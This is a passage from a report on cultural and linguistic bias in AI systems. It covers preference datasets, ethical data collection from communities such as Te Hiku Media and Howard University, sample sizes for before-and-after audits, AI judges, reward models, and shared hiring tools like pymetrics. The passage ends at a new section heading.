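Training also worked much better with varied candidates. The researchers took the requests from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and trained Llama models to favour each of the four values in turn. With separate candidates, even ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned versions beat the original only about half the time. With varied candidates from a single model, they won roughly 70–90% of the time. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from better candidates, but not that real users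 would be happier.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. An earlier dataset, HH, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 requests in Community Alignment, so a developer can see where raters disagreed instead of treating one person's choice as the answer. Raters also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

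The dataset covers no African country, and its only Indian languages are Hindi and English. A model also writes the varied candidate answers, so the dataset can reveal a preference for a traditional answer only if the model knows how to write one. A rater in Northern Nigeria might find that none of the four candidates sounds like something a sensible neighbour would say. Letting raters write their own answer would help, though it takes longer.

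### Translated and synthetic data

Translating existing data is much cheaper than collecting new data. In the Tiny Aya trials, Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English requests into 66 other languages to make about 3.1 million samples. But as they point out, translation without adaptation to local life adds no cultural diversity. A question about Thanksgiving, for example, is still about Thanksgiving in Amharic. This may be why training on the cultural samples alone helped so little.

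Text that people originally wrote in Amharic is often about Ethiopia. In the Amharic part of CulturaX, 73% of the cultural samples with a place tag concerned Ethiopia. But original text can also be unbalanced. In the Spanish part, 32% of such samples concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. A developer that counted only languages would think it had covered both countries equally well.

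Synthetic data, which software creates or assembles, can be useful when the source material is reliable. Te Hiku joined real clips of different people, along with their transcripts, to teach its speech recogniser to follow a change of speaker. The team knew what was said in the clips, and its language specialists could check the result. Asking a chatbot to invent 10,000 conversations between people in Kano is much riskier. The 21 models in Meta's study gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers by default, and a model trained on such answers would probably develop the same tendency. The developer would have to ask the chatbot for variety and then have people from Kano check the result, so it might as well ask them for some real conversations instead.

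### Three ways to collect

In 2019 Google wanted its new phone's face-unlock feature to work for people of all skin tones. *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019), a Fortune article, summarises New York Daily News reporting on how the data was collected. Workers for a contractor, Randstad, offered Black people $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game" on a phone, without making clear that the phone was capturing their faces to train facial recognition. The people they approached included students and homeless people, and many later said they hadn't known what they had signed. This case concerns race, but a company short of recordings in a minority language faces the same temptation to get them cheaply.

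The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) adds that several unnamed workers said Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and say the phone wasn't recording. Accounts differ on who chose to target homeless people. Kahn reports that some workers blamed Google managers, while a source in the Times' account said no Google manager was present when the order was given. Google suspended the research and opened an investigation. It said it had told contractors to be "truthful and transparent" and would delete the scans once the research ended.

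At Te Hiku Media, the community was in charge from the start. The tribes of the far north set up the organisation more than 30 years ago to promote the Māori language, and its archive of broadcasts became its training data. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku uses only material that people gave with full consent, and contributors keep ownership of it. The community also controls the finished model. When the speech recogniser began to misspell the regional "wh", the language specialists held back the release even though the overall error rate had improved.

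Howard University and Google collected 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Heldreth (2023) announced the project for Google in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. The team held events in several cities where local Black panellists discussed technology and data privacy with the audience, then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. Black America Web (2025) covered the dataset's release in June 2025.

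| | Google's contractors | Te Hiku Media | Howard and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Face scans | Māori speech | African American English speech |
| What contributors knew | Many said they had not understood the purpose | Full consent | Public discussion before sign-up |
| Who decides on later use | Google | Te Hiku, through its licence | Howard, though Google can use the data in its products |

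Howard owns the dataset and decides who gets a licence. At first it offered access only to historically Black colleges and universities, and it plans to consider others later. Google's right to use the data was part of the deal, so Howard can turn away Google's competitors more easily than it can turn away Google. Giving Google that right may be a fair exchange for its help, provided the speakers knew about it when they signed up.

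### Consent, pay and ownership

These cases suggest that consent depends heavily on what people hear before they agree. Where the law lets a company process face scans at all, a form that mentions facial recognition in its small print may satisfy a lawyer. But someone who thinks they are playing a game hasn't agreed to help train a model. They also can't easily change their mind later, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

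Pay can't make up for deception, but it affects who takes part and how they are treated. A $5 card appeals most to people who badly need the money. Meta's raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, which treats them as skilled workers. The rate depended on education and country, so two people could earn different amounts for the same judgement. A developer that wants to know what less educated people in poorer countries prefer should question why it pays them less for their answers.

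Ownership is harder, because one person's recording can contain other people's knowledge. A family story reveals things about relatives, and a synthetic voice can imitate the accent of a whole district. Shedlock told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is "a very Pākehā" (New Zealand European) idea, because families and tribes hold knowledge collectively. The principles Taiuru lists for Māori data governance sometimes put collective rights above an individual's. On this view, collectors need the speaker's signed consent, but it may not be enough.

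A new Māori synthetic voice from the University of Waikato follows this approach. In IEEE Spectrum's *Maori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), Keegan, who leads the work, says that three tribes connected to the voice should be its guardians, "rather than the university". Google helped fund the project with an award that was unsolicited and came without restrictions, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). A large company can evidently pay for such work without owning the result. A local firm has donated a year of hosting and computing power to run the voice, after which someone else may have to pay.

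Collective ownership needs a body that can speak for the group. Māori tribes have long had such institutions, but speakers of African American English in 32 states have no equivalent, and neither do Scottish bank customers. Howard is a credible steward, but the speakers didn't elect it. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that community governance and consent remain underdeveloped, and that few studies go back to the community after training to check the result. Any developer can do this, even where no single body represents the speakers.

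### Can inclusion do harm?

Some people object to filling gaps in the data at all. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* calls Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, "another case study in Colonisation". The complaint is that a company can take a people's language, build a product from it, keep control and call this inclusion, while the people who kept the language alive become customers. New Zealand's government suppressed the Māori language for decades, so it is understandable that its speakers would not want to hand it over now.

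Better data about a group can also help those who surveil it. Face scans used to train a phone to recognise its owner can also be used to train a police camera to recognise the same face. Accurate speech recognition for a minority language would let a government search thousands of phone calls that it once needed interpreters to follow. A group that distrusts the authorities may reasonably prefer that AI systems recognise its members' faces and speech less accurately.

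But a system can still be used on people who are left out of its training data. British police were already using facial recognition when the National Physical Laboratory found far more false matches for Black people than for White people. If better training data would narrow that gap, leaving Black faces out of it would expose more innocent people to suspicion without protecting anyone from the cameras. The objection is stronger where poor accuracy stops an authority from using a system at all, as it might with the phone calls.

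Exclusion also harms people in everyday life. African American users have had to disguise their speech to use a voice assistant. Leoni and colleagues say that the lack of good Māori language technology affects how people read, write, hear and speak the language on everyday devices, which matters a great deal for a language with few speakers. Te Hiku responded by building its own speech recogniser. It plainly wants the technology to exist, but it disputes who should control the data.

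Te Hiku Media uses a kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence to try to get the benefit without the surveillance. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must first sign a binding agreement. It forbids them to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori text and speech. Under the licence, whoever submits data through the tools remains its guardian.

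This protection also makes the data harder for legitimate users to get. Te Hiku can refuse a firm that sells phone-tapping equipment, but a clinic in New Zealand would have to sign an agreement before using Te Hiku's data. *Swivuriso* is publicly available, so a small clinic in South Africa can use it to improve its own software without asking anyone, and so can the phone-tapping firm. For a language with millions of speakers and hardly any tools, open data may do more good. A group that is small, or has good reason to fear the authorities, should be able to keep control, even if fewer products then support its language.

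The licence also depends on contract. When Kukutai wrote in April 2024, New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act didn't recognise collective privacy rights. Te Hiku can hold a company to an agreement it has signed, but the agreement doesn't stop another company from copying Māori speech off the web.

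## How can anyone tell whether a remedy worked?

To find out whether a remedy worked, and for whom, a developer or deployer needs a test that would expose faults the overall error rate can miss, and should plan it before changing the system. For example, one version of Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser misspelled the regional "wh", and a developer that looked only at the overall error rate would have released it.

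### A before-and-after test

Take the British bank whose voice assistant misheard Scottish customers. Suppose it stops cutting the audio into chunks and wants to know whether this helped. A sound test would go like this:

1. Choose the harm to measure. Word error rate is easy to count, but a missed "um" costs the customer nothing. The share of calls in which the assistant gets the request wrong is closer to the harm.
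2. Test every accent group, including those the fix wasn't meant to help.
3. Set aside recordings that nobody has used to train or adjust the system.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same recordings.
5. Repeat the test after every update to the model.
6. Check live calls as well.

The bank should write down which measure it will use before it sees any results, because a bank with ten measures can report whichever one improved. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recommends that researchers who test models for cultural bias publish their plans in advance, as many social scientists do.

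Audits before and after a fix should also compare the same groups. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face-analysis software, reuses its original subgroups after a fix to check whether results improved for the worst-served ones and whether new gaps appeared. None of the five earlier approaches in its comparison includes this second audit.

Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results for each group separately, would have exposed many of the problems in earlier sections. But *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal scores across groups are unreliable evidence of fairness when the data reflect existing disparities. Suppose an employer checks an interview-scoring tool against its managers' past decisions, and those managers marked down candidates who spoke Nigerian English. The tool could match their decisions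 equally well for every group and still repeat their prejudice.

Comparing live calls from before and after the change could mislead the bank, because customers who call in March may differ from those who call in April. It would do better to give a random half of its callers the new version for a fortnight. The bank's records can also make the system look better than it is, because some customers may disguise their accents to be understood, and one who gives up and visits a branch may not be recorded as an error. The bank should therefore count abandoned calls and ask some customers what happened.

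### How many cases?

Suppose the assistant got 15% of Scottish customers' requests wrong before the change, and the bank hopes for 10%. It wants 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. It also wants a 5% significance level, meaning that if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change one time in 20. The number of cases it needs in each sample is:

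(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two samples, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The bank therefore needs about 680 calls before the change and 680 after it, all from different customers. The same formula gives the number needed to compare two cultures. Smaller differences need far more cases:

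| Error rates to tell apart | Cases in each sample |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,830 |

At 680 cases per culture, a chatbot developer that tests 40 cultures needs 27,200 cases before the fix and as many after. If it also splits each culture by sex and three age bands, it needs 163,200 each time. Forty comparisons at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 prevents most of these but raises the number needed per culture to about 1,440.

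Existing tests are much smaller. NormAd, a widely used test of social norms, has 2,615 stories from 75 countries, about 35 per country. With 35 cases in each sample, a test can reliably distinguish a 10% error rate only from a rate of about 37% or higher. Samples of groups within a population can also be small. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risk, divided patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

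Asking the same questions before and after a fix can reduce the number of questions needed, because only the answers that change matter. If a fix corrected 7% of answers and broke 2%, about 280 questions would be enough to detect the net gain of 5 points. This doesn't help compare two cultures, because their questions and speakers differ.

Some groups will always be too small to test reliably. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a gap of 0.15 in their data. Their method detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend calling a gap "unresolved" when the test is too small to confirm it. A developer that reports "no significant difference" after testing 30 speakers of a dialect has learned almost nothing about whether a gap exists.

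### Does naming a company help?

The best-known before-and-after audit concerns skin colour and gender, not culture. In the 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs of members of parliament. The software was wrong for about 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 35% of darker-skinned women. They sent the companies the results, then published them with the companies' names.

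*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates for each company's worst-served and best-served groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
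| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The three named companies cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 points, and their overall error rates also fell. Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.5%.

The publicity may have worked, but the study does not prove that the audit caused the improvements, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM also points out. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. The study does show that large gaps could shrink within months.

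The measure has to be fixed in advance. IBM, for example, reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only predictions in which its software was at least 99% confident. The repeat audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

A year later, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested more tasks on photos of 80 celebrities. These are the gaps in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in points:

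| Company | Telling men from women | Estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

By then, audits had named both Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in telling men from women, but no audit had covered Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the task that an audit measures. The results fit that explanation, but there are no earlier figures for age, so the companies may have improved on that too. Each group also had only 20 people, and using many photos of the same person doesn't make up for having so few people.

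*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) comes closer to a test by culture, though it still concerns faces. All five systems it tested, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, identified the gender of women from the Global South less accurately than that of women from the Global North, so closing the gap on one set of photographs evidently hadn't closed it everywhere.

Public pressure could work the same way for accents, where a speech recogniser's errors are easy to count and compare. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot's default values, because companies could reasonably dispute which answers are right.

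### How scores mislead

An average can hide opposite changes, as when gains for Slovak personas offset much of Bielik's loss on Chinese ones. A single score can also mix different skills. In NormAd, a model judges whether the behaviour in a story is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule behind the question comes from another culture and doesn't apply. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, point out that one version of the test gives the model only a country's name, not that rule.

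Averaged over seven models, accuracy on the "neither" stories fell from 47% when the models were given the rule to 5% when they were given only the country. Overall accuracy fell less, from 78% to 55%, because the models could still judge many of the other stories. Rewording the question raised accuracy on the "neither" stories from 5% to 69%, but only because the models answered "neither" more often overall, including to 59% of the stories where it was wrong. A gain on NormAd, such as the 8 points that followed training with Cohere's cultural markers, could therefore reflect better judgement of manners or just a change in how often the model answers "neither".

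The format of a test can easily create or remove an apparent bias. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and made trivial changes to the format, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above others when it had to choose, but once it could answer "no preference", it did so every time. That doesn't prove the model is even-handed, since a tool that ranks job applicants has no neutral option.

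The tone of the instructions has a similar effect. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed models on the map of values that Tao and colleagues used. Changing the tone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, whereas naming the country had brought GPT-4o closer to people's answers by an average of 0.85 units. For 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models.

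All ten models that could be placed on the map still fell in its self-expression half, so the general Western lean seems real, but small improvements need to be interpreted with caution. A developer can remove much of the effect of wording by asking each question in many wordings and averaging the answers, using the same wordings before and after the fix.

Surveys are also a limited stand-in for what people want from a model. Eren and colleagues, who tuned prompts to shorten distances on this map, warn that a shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean appropriate behaviour in conversation or document work. Tests on concrete tasks may be more relevant and give more stable results. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3%, but their decisions in everyday scenarios by only 2.5%.

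A model's estimates can match people's survey answers well on average and still vary too little between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models with survey results from 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies only about half as much as people's answers did. A developer should check this variation as well as the average gap between the model's estimates and people's answers.

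Many tests treat a country as one culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises several for this, including BLEnD, a test of everyday local facts. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about daily life. People within each region largely agreed with one another on 132 questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 of them. The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west.

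The researchers had only five people per region and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, so the real regional differences may be smaller than reported. But the models they tested picked answers from northern and central India 30–40% more often than an even choice would produce. A remedy could raise a model's overall score for India by improving its fit to Delhi but not to Kolkata.

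### Training to the test

Test questions published on the web often end up in training data, so a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects checks of seven multilingual tests on ten older open models, and most found signs of this contamination.

Translation makes it harder to detect that a model was trained on the test questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) trained four models on Arabic versions of English test questions, then tested them on the originals. Checks designed for English could miss that the models had already seen the questions. This matters for cultural tests because developers often translate the same questions into dozens of languages.

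Because a developer can't undo contamination, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, keeps its questions private and publishes only scores and a few examples. But this means outsiders can't check whether the hidden questions are good. For a cultural test, people from each community could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. The testers would also have to replace some questions regularly, because every model that takes the test receives them.

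### Who judges the answers?

An evaluator can count a speech recognition system's errors by checking its output against a correct transcript, but deciding whether a story about Dhaka sounds right requires judgment. Developers increasingly leave that judgment to another model because it is fast and cheap.

*JuICE* (2026) tested such judges against 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, who marked errors in 1,050 answers. In one Bangladeshi story, a character went to a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. An Indonesian story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though many Indonesians associate it with funerals. No model caught more than 48% of the errors people found. When confirmed errors that only models had noticed were also counted, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the total, and 46% of the passages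 it flagged were confirmed errors. The researchers confirmed an error only if every human checker agreed, so some of the judge's apparent false alarms may have been reasonable.

An AI judge may agree with human raters from one community but not with those from another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the study in which people from five African communities marked cultural passages, five AI judges also scored the stories from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated strongly with those of the Luo raters (0.82–0.89) and fairly well with those of the Hausa raters (0.67–0.80), but not reliably with those of the AmaXhosa raters. The Xichangana raters, from Mozambique, gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the judges gave them 60–69. One rater objected to a patient wearing a hat in hospital, which is disrespectful there, and another to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. A developer that relied on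 these judges would have concluded that the Xichangana stories needed little work.

Other results are more encouraging. In *CURE* (2025), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.72–0.81 with those of three trained raters, though many of the disagreements concerned differences between subgroups. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with each other on how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% as closely on two more subjective measures. AI judges therefore seem most useful for facts and weakest on tone, status and local detail, which cultural remedies are often meant to improve.

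Human raters don't all agree on the right answers either. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether short examples showed a model behaving badly, for instance by stereotyping someone. The majority view was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. With five raters per country, some of those differences are probably due to chance, but a single global standard would still be hard to defend.

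Developers use AI judges to produce training data as well as test scores, so a judge's cultural bias in one round can shape the next model, as *Jury Duty* (2026) warns. If the same judge then tests that model, the bias will look like an improvement. The safest arrangement is for local people to score a sample from each community first, and for the developer to use an AI judge only where its scores match the local people's scores.

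### What can outside auditors see?

An outside auditor, like a paying customer, can usually send a system chosen inputs and record the outputs. This was enough for Gender Shades, and it lets an auditor compare rival companies' systems without their permission. But the auditor normally can't see the training data, a deployer's instructions and thresholds, or what happened to the people affected. The developer may also change the model without notice, so an audit describes the system only as it was on the test dates.

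Even an auditor with good access to a system's outputs can miss a biased design. *Saving Face* examined which celebrities the companies' software could name. About 74% of those on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% in a dataset Microsoft had released. A test that used only celebrities already on the list would not have revealed this. Amazon didn't publish its list.

Inside access helps only if the auditor asks for the right breakdown, which the early audits of pymetrics lacked.

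For very small groups, records of how a company built its system may be the best evidence available. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision procedure, the information it uses and the institution's documented practice. If a company had instructed transcribers in writing to "correct" Nigerian English, an auditor could detect the problem without collecting 680 recordings.

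## Why are local fixes said not to be enough?

If an auditor found written orders to "correct" Nigerian English, the cause of that tool's bias would be clear, and its owner could remove it. Critics of local fixes argue that most cultural bias has no single cause of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

- Bias enters at many stages of building a system.
- Many institutions use the same models.
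- AI output feeds back into culture and into training data.
- Institutions make the choices that produce the bias.

Even if all four are true, "not enough" can mean either that a local fix fails or that it is incomplete. It fails if the people it should help still suffer the harm, or soon suffer it again. It is incomplete, but still worth making, if it helps them but leaves other people with the same problem.

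### Bias enters at many stages

Before pretraining, developers pass web text through automatic filters that discard pages that are abusive, in the wrong language or apparently badly written. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these filters on pages in AAVE and pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAVE pages. They also estimated how much AAVE remained in 12 public collections of training text. It made up 0.18% of pages in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational material.

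This evidence concerns race and dialect together and doesn't show how filters treat other dialects. The direction of a filter's bias is also hard to predict. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. But two of the three filters that didn't disadvantage AAVE used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

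Switching the filters off would let in more caricature of AAVE along with the real speech. Three native speakers of AAVE read a sample of pages from C4, a widely used collection. They thought 51% of the pages with real AAVE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The unfiltered version of C4 also contained more pages that the readers found stereotyped or unsuitable.

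A filter can improve a model's test scores while making the model worse for many users. *FineVision* (2025) cites work by Pouget and colleagues, who found that training on only the English captions in a huge set of web images raised a model's scores on tests centred on the West but weakened its understanding of other cultures.

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which datasets and models disproportionately reflected the views of Western, white, university-educated and younger people. The developer also has to combine the ratings, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in which the mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement could all change how the trained model behaved.

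Reward models, which stand in for the raters, also perform unevenly across cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, gave them questions from ten cultures, each with four answers, only one of which was right for that culture. The best model chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores were lowest on questions about values. They were generally higher in languages with more data, but the top model scored 83.4% in German and 71.5% in English, perhaps because the questions differed between languages. Most of the models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on what the answer said.

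None of those ten languages is truly scarce online. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and put the accuracy of reward models in low-resource languages at 49–50%, which they equate with chance. A developer using such a model would be rewarding answers more or less at random.

A reward model is built from a pretrained model and can inherit its leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared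 even when the ratings and the training method were identical. It resembles the contrast between individualist and collectivist values, though the two groups of models don't represent national cultures. If a developer recruited new raters in Lagos, a reward model trained on their ratings might therefore still inherit some of the pretrained model's values.

Safety filters, which block harmful requests and answers, mostly began with English. *CultureGuard* (2025) gives one filter's F1 score on harmful requests as 75 in English and between 20 and 39 in six other languages, including German and French. Newer filters cover up to 119 languages, but they rely heavily on safety data machine-translated from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Translation can't supply local meaning. For example, *TWGuard* (2026) points out that the Chinese word *xífù* commonly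 means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere.

Repairs can have the same limits as the original system. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises tests in which researchers corrected a model's facts in English, but the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

The evidence for this premise is broad, but it doesn't show that every stage is biased. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) derived quality filters for other languages from English ones. The derived filters worked as well as filters built for several languages from the start, and the researchers found no added English-centred bias. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two ways of acting in a situation. Groups of different nationality,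 age and gender chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. These similar rates are limited evidence of agreement, because two groups can have the same overall rate and still disagree about most individual cases.

Some biases do have a single source. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for a bias towards harmless options in versions of the public model OLMo 3.1 saved at each stage of training. The bias barely changed until preference training on chat answers, when it jumped. A related model whose preference training used reasoning problems never developed it. This bias wasn't cultural, but a developer could trace a cultural one in the same way.

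Changing one stage can also achieve a lot. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta changed only how a model wrote the candidate answers for raters, training captured values it had previously missed.

Because bias can enter at many stages, most fixes to a single stage are incomplete. A fix fails completely only when a stage it left unchanged brings the bias back, as a base model's values might after training on new ratings. Other fixes help some cultures more than others. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that retraining can move the bias from one culture to another. Prompting leaves the worst-served cultures behind, though it probably doesn't widen the gap, contrary to what Arora and colleagues believe.

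### Many institutions share the same models

Suppose someone applies for four jobs that would suit them, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the four tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four reject this person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%. If all four employers use the same tool, and it gives the person the same result every time, the chance is 20%.

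| Wrong rejections per person | Four independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 people | 8,000 people |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0 |
| 3 | 256 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,000 |

Both cases produce 8,000 wrong rejections. With independent tools, these are spread over 5,904 people, nearly all of whom still pass at least one screening, while a shared tool rejects the same 2,000 people at every screening.

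The best real-world evidence comes from pymetrics, the hiring platform, and concerns race. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The system worked like this:

1. The employer chose at least 50 current employees in the role.
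2. Those employees played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.
3. pymetrics trained a model to tell their results from those of random people in its database.
4. Applicants played the same kinds of games, and the model scored them from 0 to 1.
5. pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, which was 58% on average. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

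The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. A position shows adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
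| Missing recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 |
| Missing recommendations as a share of all the group's applications | 7.45% | 3.75% |

"Missing recommendations" are the additional recommendations the group would have received at those positions if it had passed at the best group's rate. The Asian figure is larger because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications, but Black applicants lost twice as much in proportion.

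Both counts are approximate. Comparing each group with whichever group did best exaggerates the gap where the best group was partly lucky. But the study probably missed some disparities, because about 60% of applicants gave no race and it left out any group with fewer than 30 known applicants for a position.

The company's researchers had missed these disparities because they pooled every position. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black, 53.3% of Asian and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the test's 80% threshold. Stanford HAI uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the problem. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black applicants for warehouse work and 40% for finance, and 60% of white applicants for both. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two jobs, the tool recommends 60% of each group overall, and the pooled figures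 show no disparity. But for the finance job, the rate for Black applicants is only 67% of the rate for white applicants, which fails the test.

pymetrics had already tried a local fix. It aimed to remove group disparities from each model before using it, and a study that it funded confirmed this for seven models. Disparities still appeared among real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the people on whose results the company balanced the model.

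### How often did the same people lose everywhere?

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% received none, or about 21 people. If every decision were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, roughly 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have received none.

Shared models explain some of this. Forty-two models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer was also rejected by the others using the same model. Game results also stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor result could count against an applicant for that long.

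But some people are better suited to these jobs than others, and careful assessors working separately would often turn down the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of suitability. They point to an earlier study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The data from that study show no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. However, Kline and colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing, which limits the comparison because separate employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same one.

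The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. Because people can't apply for everything, the researchers then limited each person to positions connected to their actual choices through shared applicants. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

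These games didn't involve speech or customs. A shared tool that scored spoken interviews might concentrate its errors on the same applicants even more, since a person's accent hardly changes between interviews.

Sharing a tool also makes some local fixes more powerful. In the example with four employers, if one switches to an independent tool that is just as inaccurate, the chance of losing all four jobs falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the vendor instead cuts the shared tool's error rate from 20% to 5%, applicants to all four employers benefit, so a repair by one company is a systemic fix.

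Switching tools helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. The 21 models in Meta's study leaned towards the same values when they answered in English, so an employer who replaced one with another might gain very little. When tools share a bias, a fix by one employer is incomplete, but it can still get someone a job.

### AI output feeds back into culture

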